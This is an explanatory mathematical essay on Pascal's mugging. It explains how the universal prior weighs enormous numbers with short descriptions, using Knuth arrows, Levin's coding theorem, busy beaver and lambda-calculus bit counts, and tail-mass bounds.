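# How much probability a universal prior gives to enormous outcomes with short descriptions

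## Huge numbers, short programs and the universal prior

A universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves the hypothesis's weight for every extra bit the program needs. This formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov founded the theory behind it in the 1960s. Under this rule, an enormous outcome can still get a substantial weight if its description is short. A program of a few lines can specify a number with too many digits to write out using all the matter in the observable universe. If that number counts lives, or anything else whose importance scales with its quantity, then as programs get longer, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

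The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated this with a robbery in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that, if refused, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation; the number is finite.) Almost everyone would keep the money, but an agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes seems obliged to pay unless the chance that the stranger can carry out his threat is as small as about one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

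The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. Yudkowsky thinks the wager is easy to deal with. For every god who rewards belief there is a possible god who rewards disbelief, and since the payoffs are all infinite, and so supposedly equal, one can argue that they cancel. This argument doesn't work for finite payoffs, because if the probabilities for and against paying differ even slightly, the agent has to multiply the difference by 3↑↑↑↑3.

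A prior that penalizes complexity makes the stranger's story improbable, but the penalty barely grows with the number of people he threatens. Yudkowsky agrees that the story is extremely complicated. For the threat to be real, our world has to be a simulation running inside an outer environment with room for arbitrarily large computations, and the stranger has to be in touch with an operator there. Specifying all this takes many more bits than the English phrase suggests, and the probability falls exponentially with the number of bits. But those bits describe the mechanism, which would be much the same whether he threatens a thousand people or 3↑↑↑↑3. Naming the number takes additional bits, but only a few for a number like 3↑↑↑↑3. The stranger can therefore multiply the stakes almost without limit while barely lengthening his story.

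Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in 2006, and later published the problem without a solution. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried about an artificial agent that actually calculated this way and had no instinct to dismiss the mugger.

### Up-arrow notation

Knuth (1976) introduced the arrows in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, an essay about how large finite numbers can get. Multiplication is repeated addition, so x × n is n copies of x added together. One arrow repeats multiplication, so x↑n is n copies of x multiplied together, which is ordinary exponentiation. Two arrows repeat exponentiation, so x↑↑n is x↑(x↑(…↑x)) with n copies of x, worked out from the right. Each further arrow repeats the operation with one fewer arrow in the same way. The results with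 threes are as follows.

| Expression | Unfolds to | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3↑↑4 | 3↑(3↑↑3) | a number with about 3.6 trillion digits |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | start with 3, replace it by a tower of that many threes, and repeat about 3↑↑↑3 times |

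For a physical comparison, Knuth imagined a cube 40 billion light years on each side, packed with little cubes smaller than protons. It would hold fewer than 10^125 of them, so the count has at most 125 digits. A tower of four threes has trillions of digits, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. The mugger's number uses four arrows, but three would be enough for everything that follows. Knuth's own example was 10↑↑↑↑3, and he remarked that it is still very small as finite numbers go, since almost all of them are larger.

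A merely tiny probability does not offset outcomes this large. Yudkowsky asks the reader to write a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1, and to multiply 3↑↑↑↑3 by that. He says the answer is pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3, and the arithmetic supports him. The Bible has a few million characters, so multiplying 3↑↑4 by this fraction removes a few million of its 3.6 trillion digits, or about one in a million. The number of digits in 3↑↑5 is itself trillions of digits long, so removing a few million digits makes no visible difference to that count. At 3↑↑↑3, no notation in ordinary use could show the change.

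Yet a short program can specify the number. Each arrow is a loop around the operation before it, so a program for 3↑↑↑3 needs a way to multiply, a few nested loops and the number 3. The program's length in bits depends on the programming language, but not on how many digits the number has. No physical computer could finish running the program, but it would finish in principle, and the weight a universal prior gives it depends only on its length. Yudkowsky opens his post with this point, that the standard formal versions of Occam's razor penalize a program's size but not its running time or memory use.

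### From program length to probability

When program lengths are turned into probabilities, the probabilities must not add up to more than 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, and a program of L bits got weight 2^−L, the 2^L strings of each length L would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

The solution is to require programs to be self-delimiting, which means that the computer can tell from the bits themselves where a program ends. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) gives the condition that adding characters to the end of a valid program never yields another valid program. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

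The weights add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. If a computer reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses, a given program of L bits appears at the start of the series with probability 2^−L. No series can begin with two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1. (For a real computer the sum is less than 1, because some series never lead to a program that halts.) A stop symbol at the end of each program would also work, but only if the machine rejects anything that comes after the symbol, as Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. If it accepted padded copies as further valid programs, the sum could exceed 1.

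Two definitions rest on this. Fix a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, and call it the reference machine. The description length K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x; it also goes by the name of prefix Kolmogorov complexity. The universal prior m(x) is the probability that the reference machine, fed with coin tosses, halts with x as its output:

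m(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of p. Every program for x contributes to m(x), while K(x) looks only at the shortest. In principle, then, a number with no short program might still collect a lot of probability from a great crowd of long ones.

Levin's coding theorem rules this out by showing that m(x) equals 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. m(x) is at least 2^−K(x) because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The upper bound holds because an output with many long programs must also have a short one. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026) shows that if k programs of n bits all output x, some program of about n − log₂ k bits also outputs x, give or take a constant. For example, if a thousand 100-bit programs output x, so does some program of about 90 bits, give or take the same constant.

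The proof constructs the short program. Levin (2026) gives it in a few lines in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first printed in 1984. The paper uses natural logarithms; this version uses bits. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel, and as more of them halt, the known lower bound on m(x) rises for each x. Whenever the bound for some x passes a new threshold 2^−n, the algorithm cuts a new slice of width about 2^−n from the line between 0 and 1 and labels it x. The widths for any one x form a halving series, so they add up to no more than about m(x), and the slices for all x fit on the line. Each slice's name is the shortest binary fraction that marks out an interval inside it, which takes only a bit or two more than n. A fixed decoder can read the name, repeat the slicing until it reaches the right slice, and print the label.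 So x has a program of about −log₂ m(x) bits, plus the length of the decoder.

The theorem means that K(x), the length of the shortest program for x, gives both an upper and a lower bound on the probability of a huge number x. Nobody can compute K(x) in general, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt; Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) call this the main drawback of algorithmic probability. But anyone who writes down an n-bit program for 3↑↑↑3 has proved that m(3↑↑↑3) is at least 2^−n. Lower bounds like this, which the mugger's argument needs, are easy to find for large numbers.

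He needs a lower bound on the prior probability of a world in which 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, whereas m(3↑↑↑3) is only the chance that a random program prints that number. He can get this bound by taking a program for such a world with the number left blank and putting the shortest program for the number in front of it. The combined length is K(3↑↑↑3) plus the length of the world program, and the probability is at least 2 to the minus that total.

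### Why "universal"

The prior m is called universal because, for any probability distribution that a program can compute, m gives every x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that distribution gives it, and the fraction does not depend on x. Summable sequences in general have no member that dominates the rest in this way. As Levin notes, for any such sequence there is another that becomes infinitely larger by comparison. A dominating sequence does exist among those that a program can approximate from below, because there are only as many of these as there are programs, and one can list them. Call them r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each with a sum of at most 1. Levin mixes them all, giving rᵢ the weight 1/(2i²). The mixture still sums to less than 1, is never smaller than rᵢ/(2i²) for any i, and agrees with the coin-toss definition of m up to a constant factor. So if some computable distribution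 gives enormous numbers a relatively high probability, m gives them at least a fixed fraction of that probability.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe the prior as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. The prior penalizes hypotheses for length, but it never gives a computable hypothesis probability zero. The mugger's story is computable, so it gets some probability however elaborate it is.

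Solomonoff's own version, usually written M, covers sequences that may be infinite. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, describe M(z) as the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses prints an output beginning with z, whether or not it ever stops. M suits predicting the next observation from earlier ones, while m suits the sizes of outcomes, because it divides its total probability among separate finite objects.

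All of this depends on the choice of reference machine, but only to a limited extent. A program written for one universal computer will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so switching machines changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, adds that for reasonable machines the constant is of reasonable size. Rathmanner and Hutter call the universal prior completely objective, which seems too strong. Adding a constant to K multiplies m by a constant factor, and a thousand-bit interpreter can shift a probability by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. The theorem also permits perverse machines. On one of them the single bit 1 could mean "print 3↑↑↑3", which would give that number a probability of at least one half. Another could require a million-bit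 preamble before printing anything above a trillion. The probability of 3↑↑↑3 is therefore definite only once a machine has been chosen. Questions about how fast probabilities fall, or whether a sum is finite, have the same answer on every machine, up to a constant factor at most.

### Expected utility and three questions

The remaining ingredient is the decision rule. A utility function U attaches to each outcome x a number saying how good it is. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times utility:

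EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · U(x).

Under this rule, you choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that each life counts equally, and that the probability that N people die is higher by p if you refuse to pay the mugger than if you pay. Then paying is the better choice if p times N times the value of a life is more than five dollars.

The universal prior gives a thousand-bit hypothesis a weight of 2^−1000. A summary of the problem on LessWrong, a discussion forum, greatly understates this penalty. It describes the prior as inversely proportional to the length of the description, which would make the weight about one in a thousand. Even the correct penalty is not obviously enough to offset a number as large as 3↑↑↑3.

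Whether it helps in the end depends on three things that the mugging runs together:

- Does a single huge outcome with a short code get appreciable probability?
- How fast does the tail mass, the total probability of all outcomes larger than N, fall as N grows?
- Is probability times payoff summable, so that expected utility has a finite value at all?

The mugging and divergent expected utility can each occur without the other. If a prior puts probability 2^−1000 on 3↑↑↑3 and zero on anything larger, every expected utility is finite, but the mugger still wins because that one outcome dominates the sum. A prior that gives each positive whole number N the probability 1/(N(N+1)) has the opposite problem. These probabilities add up to 1, and 3↑↑↑3 gets roughly one over its own square, so a threat of that size adds almost nothing to the expected utility. But the tail mass beyond N is 1/(N+1),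 which shrinks too slowly. If utility is proportional to N, the expected utility is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit even though no single outcome dominates it. If utility grows only as the logarithm of N, the same prior gives a finite expected utility.

The universal prior gives 3↑↑↑3 more probability than most numbers near it, because its description is much shorter. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that, under priors of this kind, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

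## How few bits it takes to specify 3↑↑↑3

A program for 3↑↑↑3 needs only three loops. In this sketch, each function starts from 1 and repeats an operation n times. The function on the first line multiplies by 3, and the other two each apply the function from the line above.

```
power(n):  r = 1; repeat n times: r = 3 × r       gives 3↑n
tower(n):  r = 1; repeat n times: r = power(r)    gives 3↑↑n
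giant(n):  r = 1; repeat n times: r = tower(r)    gives 3↑↑↑n
print giant(3)
```

The last line takes r from 1 to tower(1), which is 3, then to tower(3), which is 7,625,597,484,987, and then to a tower of that many threes, which is 3↑↑↑3. Adding one more line of the same form makes the program print 3↑↑↑↑3 instead. Tromp (2023), in *The largest number representable in 64 bits*, calls this step "upify". It turns the function for k arrows into the function for k+1 arrows. For a great many arrows, the program can put this step in a loop, and specifying the number of arrows then takes only the bits needed to write it down.

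To turn this into a count of bits we need a programming language with no built-in arithmetic, so that nothing comes free. The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church devised around 1930, is one. It contains only functions, and it represents the number n as the function that applies another function n times. Every number is therefore already a loop. Tromp's binary version writes these expressions in bits, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* gives the rules: two bits to define a function, two to apply one, and two or more to refer to a variable. Under these rules the number 3 takes 21 bits, and the following program takes 52:

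(λt. t t t (λx. x t) (λx. x)) (λf. λx. f (f (f x)))

The last bracket is the number 3, which the program names t. Applying a number a to a number b yields b to the power a, so "t t" is 27 and "t t t" is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Starting from 1, the program then replaces x with 3 to the power x that many times, which gives exactly 3↑↑↑3. A version with a separate loop for each arrow takes 57 bits, and each further arrow adds 13, so the mugger's original 3↑↑↑↑3 takes at most 70 bits, less than nine characters of ordinary text.

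### Record-holding programs

Nobody has shown that 52 bits is the minimum for 3↑↑↑3. But if the goal is just to get past a number of this size, people have been looking for the smallest programs for decades. Tibor Radó started the search in 1962 with the busy beaver game, which uses Turing machines. A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, following a table. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, the table says what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Players look for the machine with a given number of states that does the most on a blank tape before it halts. They keep two scores, the number of steps the machine takes and the number of ones it leaves on the tape. (Both scores eventually outgrow every computable function of the number of states.)

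With five states and two symbols the longest possible run is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, nobody knows the maximum. In June 2025 a pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, found the machine that still held the record in November 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 for both scores. (The fractional height means a tower slightly taller than eight tens.)

To see where this lies, write it between two powers of the mugger's kind:

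| Number | Written as towers |
| --- | --- |
| 3↑↑↑4 | 3↑↑3↑↑(7.6 trillion) |
| six-state record | 10↑↑10↑↑(10↑↑8.1) |
| 3↑↑↑5 | 3↑↑3↑↑(3↑↑7.6 trillion) |

The two outer operations are the same in each row except for the base, and using 10 instead of 3 makes no more difference than adding a level or two of height, so the comparison depends on the terms in brackets. A tower of three tens is already far more than 7.6 trillion, so the record is above 3↑↑↑4. A tower of eight or nine tens is far less than a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, so the record is below 3↑↑↑5. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* gives a rounder bound of 2↑↑↑5, which counts only steps. That bound equals 2↑↑2↑↑65,536, which is above 3↑↑↑3 but below 3↑↑↑4, so it is a considerable underestimate.

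The machine uses the same trick as the sketch. Shawn Ligocki, who has long searched for busy beavers, explains in a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that Turing machines can add easily, a loop around addition gives multiplication, a loop around that gives exponentiation, and so on. On each pass of its main loop, the record machine applies a function that grows about as fast as ↑↑, then checks a remainder and either halts or repeats. It completes a few passes before the remainder happens to be the one that makes it halt.

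All of this comes from a table with twelve entries, one for each combination of six states and two symbols. Each entry has 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 possibilities: two symbols to write, two directions to move, and seven things to do next (enter one of six states, or halt). There are 28^12, or about 2.3 × 10^17, possible tables, so specifying one takes about 58 bits. A program that must also specify the number of states needs a few more.

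Lambda calculus programs produce larger numbers with fewer bits. Most figures in the table below come from *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026), and the 40-bit and 48-bit cases come from BusyBeaverWiki. Tromp's encoding of the six-state Turing machine's transition table is 60 bits long because it uses a whole number of bits for each part of an entry.

| Program | Bits | Size reached | What counts |
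| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-state Turing machine | 60 | about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 | steps; the ones written come to about the same |
| Seven-state Turing machine | 70 | beyond 2↑…↑3 with eleven arrows | steps |
| 14-state Turing machine | 168 | beyond Graham's number | steps |
| Lambda calculus | 40 | about 10↑↑↑16 | length of the output in bits |
| Lambda calculus | 48 | beyond 10↑↑↑↑4 | length of the output in bits |
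| Lambda calculus | 49 | beyond Graham's number | the number output |

Graham's number comes from a proof in combinatorics and is a common benchmark for large numbers. It is the result of starting with n = 4 and replacing n with 3↑…↑3, with n arrows, 64 times. The first replacement gives 3↑↑↑↑3. A 49-bit program produces a number larger than Graham's number because it repeatedly uses each result as the next number of arrows.

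The difference between steps and output matters in principle, because a prior over numbers assigns probability to the numbers that programs print, and a machine can run for a very long time and print nothing. It matters little at these sizes, because the six-state machine's scores for steps and output are indistinguishable in arrow notation, and a program can always simulate another and print its step count.

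These lengths are upper limits, and they keep falling. In 2023, Tromp's shortest program for exceeding Graham's number was 63 bits long. The smallest Turing machine known to run for more than that number of steps had 91 states in 2010 and 14 in 2024, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Graham's number*. Seven states might be enough, but Tromp has bet Ligocki $1,000 that no one will prove it within ten years.

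### What the lengths say about probability

An n-bit program gives a lower bound of 2^−n on the prior only if the language is a suitable reference machine. The language must be optimal, meaning that its shortest description of any object is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. A language that can run every program isn't necessarily optimal. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that reads its programs in unary, as a string of ones. It can imitate any other machine, but a hundred-bit program might become a string of 2^100 ones.

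Turing machine tables aren't optimal either, because they waste bits. Renaming the five states other than the starting one gives 120 different tables that do the same thing. (These duplicates help the mugger if the table is drawn at random, because the chance of drawing one of the record machine's tables is 120 in 2.3 × 10^17, or about one in two quadrillion.) The number of duplicates grows with the number of states, so the number of wasted bits has no upper limit.

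Plain binary lambda calculus also fails, because it cannot store raw data compactly. Tromp fixes this by letting a program include arbitrary bits after the lambda expression. The resulting language is optimal, and converting an old program adds only two bits, for a wrapper that ignores the data.

On that machine the 52-bit program becomes one of 54 bits, so K(3↑↑↑3) is at most 54 and m(3↑↑↑3) is at least 2^−54, or about one in 18 quadrillion. For 3↑↑↑↑3 the lower bound is 2^−72, about one in 5 × 10^21. The 49-bit program prints a number larger than Graham's number, and that number has probability at least 2^−51, a higher lower bound than the one for 3↑↑↑3. Under this prior, a far larger number can have a higher probability than a smaller one if a slightly shorter program prints it.

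Estimates of how much another sensible language would change this count vary a lot. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) collect several in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin thought a version of his construction might reduce the difference to tens of bits, and he noted that only differences that small are acceptable when the complexity is in an exponent, as it is in a universal prior. Tromp has compressed a universal program, one that can run any other, to 425 bits in a close relative of the lambda calculus. Bauwens and his coauthors themselves suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on interpreters that once fitted into a few kilobytes of memory.

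If translation adds 425 bits, the bound on m(3↑↑↑3) falls from 2^−54 to 2^−479, or about 10^−144. If it adds 100,000 bits, the bound falls to about 10^−30,000. A prior this vague would be useless for most purposes, but the difference doesn't matter here because multiplying by 10^−30,000 removes only thirty thousand digits, and even 3↑↑4 has 3.6 trillion. The 100,000-bit figure is also much too high for this particular number, because the lambda program can be translated into Python without writing an interpreter for it. The four-line sketch above does this in under 200 characters, or 1,600 bits.

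### Machines built to change the answer

Perverse machines like the two described earlier can change these figures by any amount. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that for any two strings, a suitable universal machine reverses which is simpler. Tromp calls this sort of thing cheating, and adds that people can recognize it afterwards but can't define it formally.

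Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the formal definition of a universal prior rules out very little. They study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior over environments. They observe that multiplying any universal prior by 0.001 and giving the remaining 0.999 to any single computable environment produces another universal prior. The same construction works for numbers, so some universal prior gives 3↑↑↑3 a probability of 0.999.

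Their other construction makes descriptions longer. For any m chosen in advance, they build a universal machine on which every program starts with an m-bit preamble, so no program has m bits or fewer. The description length of 3↑↑↑3 on this machine is therefore more than m. The number's probability need not fall much, though, because the same program can follow any of the 2^m preambles, and the weights of these copies add up to the original program's weight. The probability falls by a factor of 2^m only if the machine accepts a single preamble.

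For a machine like that to protect an agent from the mugger by bringing the probability of 3↑↑↑3 down to around one over 3↑↑↑3, its preamble would need about log₂(3↑↑↑3) bits, which is itself a tower of threes only one level shorter. Such a machine is still easy to describe. Leike and Hutter calculate that specifying their machine on an ordinary one takes little more than K(m) bits beyond the description of the ordinary machine, where m is the preamble's length, and this m has a short description. In the other direction, an interpreter that runs ordinary programs on the odd machine takes m bits. A rule that both interpreters must be short would therefore exclude the odd machine, but "short" has to be defined relative to some machine. Leike and Hutter object that the rule only moves the arbitrary choice back a step. They also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines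 by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the averaging process he used does not converge.

I don't think this rescues anyone from the mugger.

The choice of machine fixes the length of the preamble. The mugger can then name 3↑↑↑4 instead, which takes a few more bits and makes even that preamble negligible.

### Most numbers of this size are not cheap

3↑↑↑3 has a much shorter program than most numbers near its size. There are fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits, and each prints at most one number, so fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers below N have a program more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N. Similarly, *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states that the first n bits of a random sequence have a description length of at least n minus a constant.

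A typical number near 3↑↑↑3 therefore has no description much shorter than its own binary digits, and its prior probability is roughly one over its size, or less. If the mugger threatened that many people, the number's low prior probability alone would offset the stakes. But he couldn't make that threat, because he would never finish saying the number. Any number he can name in a sentence is one of the rare ones with short descriptions.

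### From a number to a world

Describing a world in which N lives depend on five dollars takes more bits than naming N. Call the extra bits the mechanism cost, c. As the blank-filling argument showed, one program for such a world can serve for every N, so

P(a world with N lives at stake) ≥ 2^−(K(N) + c),

up to a constant factor. Multiplying by N gives an expected stake of at least 2^(log₂ N − K(N) − c) lives. For the complexity penalty to bring this down to one life, K(N) + c has to reach log₂ N.

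| Stakes N | Bits of penalty needed (log₂ N) |
| --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 60 |
| 10^80, roughly the atoms in the observable universe | 266 |
| a googol, 10^100 | 332 |
| a googolplex, 10 to the power of a googol | 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | about 1.6 times a tower of threes one level shorter |

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses the third and fourth rows to show where the problem starts. If the mugger, who now calls himself a "Matrix Lord", offers to save a googol lives, the complexity of his story is a good objection. Yudkowsky compares him to Thor, who is easier to talk about than Maxwell's equations but would take a much longer program to simulate. The story needs only 332 bits of complexity, about the length of 42 characters of text, to offset a googol lives. It very plausibly has that many, since Tromp's universal program alone takes 425 bits in compressed form.

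If the mugger offers a googolplex lives, the same reply requires the story to take about a googol bits to specify, which is 10^20 times the number of atoms in the observable universe. But only the number in the story has changed, and a googolplex is barely harder to specify than a googol.

The value of c need not grow with N, because a higher universe with room for computations of any size is simpler to describe than one with a particular huge memory limit. In the universe without a limit, N appears only once, as a setting that the mugger chooses. If the laws instead had to specify a memory limit, and each larger threat required a new one, c would grow with N. The bits needed to pick out the agent's own place among so many people are counted separately and may well grow with N.

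The table also shows why Yudkowsky objects to the version of the mugging that Nick Bostrom wrote for a journal, in which the mugger offers 10^18 days of happiness. Sixty bits are enough to offset that offer. Yudkowsky says he would readily give odds of less than one in 10^18 that a random person is a Matrix Lord, and anyone who does so can refuse to pay while keeping both the prior and expected utility. He thinks the same is true of ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, with its 10^80 atoms.

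He thinks the mugger must threaten a double-exponential number of people, such as 10^(10^100), to outweigh a penalty that is exponential in the number of bits. How large the top exponent must be depends on c. If the mechanism takes a million bits, the penalty is about 10^−301,030, and a threat against 10^(10^6) people outweighs it. If it takes a billion bits, a threat against 10^(10^9) people is enough.

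## How much probability lies beyond a given size

The bounds so far each concern a single number. The probability that more than 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake covers infinitely many numbers, so it calls for the tail mass T(N), the sum of m(k) over all k greater than N. Barmpalias (2018), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, defines the probability of any set of outputs in the same way, so T(N) is the probability that the reference machine, fed with coin tosses, halts and prints a number greater than N.

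T(N) goes to zero as N grows, though it can do so very slowly. It goes to zero because the values of m add up to at most 1, and the remainder of a convergent sum after its first N terms always goes to zero.

### The shape of the prior over whole numbers

Barmpalias notes that the probability that the machine prints an n-bit string is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, so the n-digit binary numbers together are about as probable as the number n. Any program that prints an n-digit number becomes a program for n if you add an instruction to count the digits, so the n-digit numbers can't have much more probability than n. Conversely, any program for n becomes a program for 2^(n−1) if you add an instruction to print a one followed by n−1 zeros, so they can't have much less.

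That second step also shows how unevenly the probability is spread. For every n, the number 2^(n−1) alone has a fixed fraction of the probability of all n-digit binary numbers. There are 2^(n−1) such numbers, so the average probability near N is about m(n)/N, where n is the number of binary digits in N. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most numbers near N have a probability of roughly 1/N or less. Their probability can't be much lower than 1/N, because a computable distribution can give each k a probability proportional to 1/(k log² k), and m gives every k at least a fixed fraction of that.

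A typical number near 10^80 has a probability somewhat below 10^−80, while a power of two in the same range is about 10^80 times as probable, up to a constant factor.

Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi (1997), in *The Miraculous Universal Distribution*, describe a consequence of this for the running time of algorithms. The basic version of quicksort, a common sorting method, takes time proportional to n log n on most lists of n items, but n² on a list already in order. If you draw the lists from the universal prior, the average time is also proportional to n², because a list in order has a short description. Li and Vitányi proved that essentially the same holds for every algorithm. The slowest input always has a short description, "the input of size n on which this algorithm runs slowest", so its share of the probability doesn't vanish as n grows.

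### Why the tail is heavier than any computable one

Take any function f that a program can compute, that never decreases, and that grows without limit, however slowly. For convenience let f(0) = 1, and define

a(k) = 1/f(k−1) − 1/f(k), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

None of these terms is negative. If you add up all the terms after the Nth, everything cancels except 1/f(N). The whole series adds up to 1, so it is a computable probability distribution whose tail beyond N is exactly 1/f(N). The universal prior gives each k at least c times a(k), where c is a positive constant that depends on f but not on k. Adding this up over all k greater than N gives

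T(N) ≥ c / f(N).

Bauwens (2013), in *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, states more generally that the tails of m are, up to a constant factor, at least as large as those of any convergent computable series.

In fact they are larger by a factor that grows without limit. Let P be a computable distribution and t(N) its tail. The tail is computable too, because it is 1 minus the probabilities of the numbers up to N. Now use the construction with a tail of √t(N) in place of 1/f(N), which also falls to zero but more slowly. The result is that T(N) is at least c√t(N), so T(N) divided by t(N) is at least c/√t(N), and that goes to infinity. (If t(N) reaches zero there is nothing to prove, since T(N) never does.)

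The function f can grow extremely slowly. Suppose f(N) is one plus the number of times you can take the base-3 logarithm of N before reaching 1. At N = 3↑↑↑3, a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, f is still only about 7.6 trillion. A slower-growing choice is one plus the largest n for which 3↑↑↑n is no more than N. At 3↑↑↑3 this is 4, so the tail mass there is at least c/4. A slower-growing f needs a longer program, which lowers c, since c is roughly 2 to the minus the program's length. But an extra loop adds only a few bits.

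There is a more direct way to see how little the threshold matters. Take all the programs that print a number greater than N, and add d bits to each that turn its output k into 3↑↑↑k. The new programs print numbers greater than 3↑↑↑N, and their total probability is 2^−d times what it was. So

T(3↑↑↑N) ≥ 2^−d · T(N),

with the same d for every N. Moving the threshold from N to 3↑↑↑N therefore reduces the tail mass by at most a constant factor. Any other increasing function that a program can compute would do in place of 3↑↑↑k, with its own value of d. No computable distribution with an infinite tail behaves like this for all such functions.

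### Four tails compared

Three computable distributions make useful comparisons:

- The geometric distribution gives k the probability 2^−k, so its tail beyond N is 2^−N.
- The power law is the earlier example 1/(k(k+1)), with a tail of 1/(N+1).
- The logarithmic law starts at k = 2 and gives k the probability 1/log₂ k − 1/log₂(k+1), which is close to a constant times 1/(k log² k). Its tail is 1/log₂(N+1).

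For m, the table uses the machine from the previous section, Tromp's lambda calculus with room for raw data, and each entry comes from a single program. Applying the lambda calculus number 2 to itself repeatedly builds a tower of twos. The program

(λt. t t t t t) (λf. λx. f (f x))

takes 38 bits and gives 2^65,536, which is greater than 10^80. With a sixth t it takes 42 bits and gives 2 to the power of that number, which is greater than a googolplex. For 3↑↑↑3 the 49-bit program that passes Graham's number is enough. The wrapper adds two bits in each case.

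| Threshold N | Geometric | Power law | Logarithmic law | Universal prior m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^80 | 2^−(10^80) | 10^−80 | about 1/266 | at least 2^−40, or 9 × 10^−13 |
| a googolplex | 2^−googolplex | 1/googolplex | about 3 × 10^−101 | at least 2^−44, or 6 × 10^−14 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 2^−(3↑↑↑3) | 1/(3↑↑↑3) | 1 over about 1.6 times a tower of threes one level shorter | at least 2^−51, or 4 × 10^−16 |

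In the first row, the figure for the logarithmic law is larger than the one for m. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the figure for m is only a lower bound and the theorem allows for a constant factor. In the second row, the lower bound for m is about 10^87 times the tail of the logarithmic law.

Going from 10^80 to 3↑↑↑3 lowers the bound for m by eleven bits, a factor of about two thousand. The true tail mass might fall by more, since the mass beyond 10^80 could be well above 2^−40. But it can't fall by a factor of more than 2^51, because it starts below 1 and ends no lower than 2^−51.

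### Why upper bounds are scarce

The last column has no upper bounds because showing that T(N) is below 2^−n requires ruling out every program of n bits or fewer that might print a number greater than N, including programs that have run for a long time and might still halt. A lower bound requires only one program that prints such a number.

A bound of this kind could in principle settle famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can search for a counterexample and, if it finds one, print the number of steps it took. If the program has at most n bits and T(N) is below 2^−n, it can't halt after more than N steps, because it would then print a number greater than N with probability at least 2^−n. Running the program for N steps would therefore decide the conjecture. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov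 Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, prove a more general theorem. For some constant c, any number greater than the largest one with a description of n + c bits is enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt.

No program can compute, for every n, an N with T(N) below 2^−n. Suppose one could. Then another program could run it on a given n and print N + 1. This second program only has to specify n, so its length is at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant, and N + 1 has probability at least a constant times 1/n². But N + 1 is in the tail, whose total probability is below 2^−n. This is a contradiction for large n, because 2^−n shrinks faster than 1/n².

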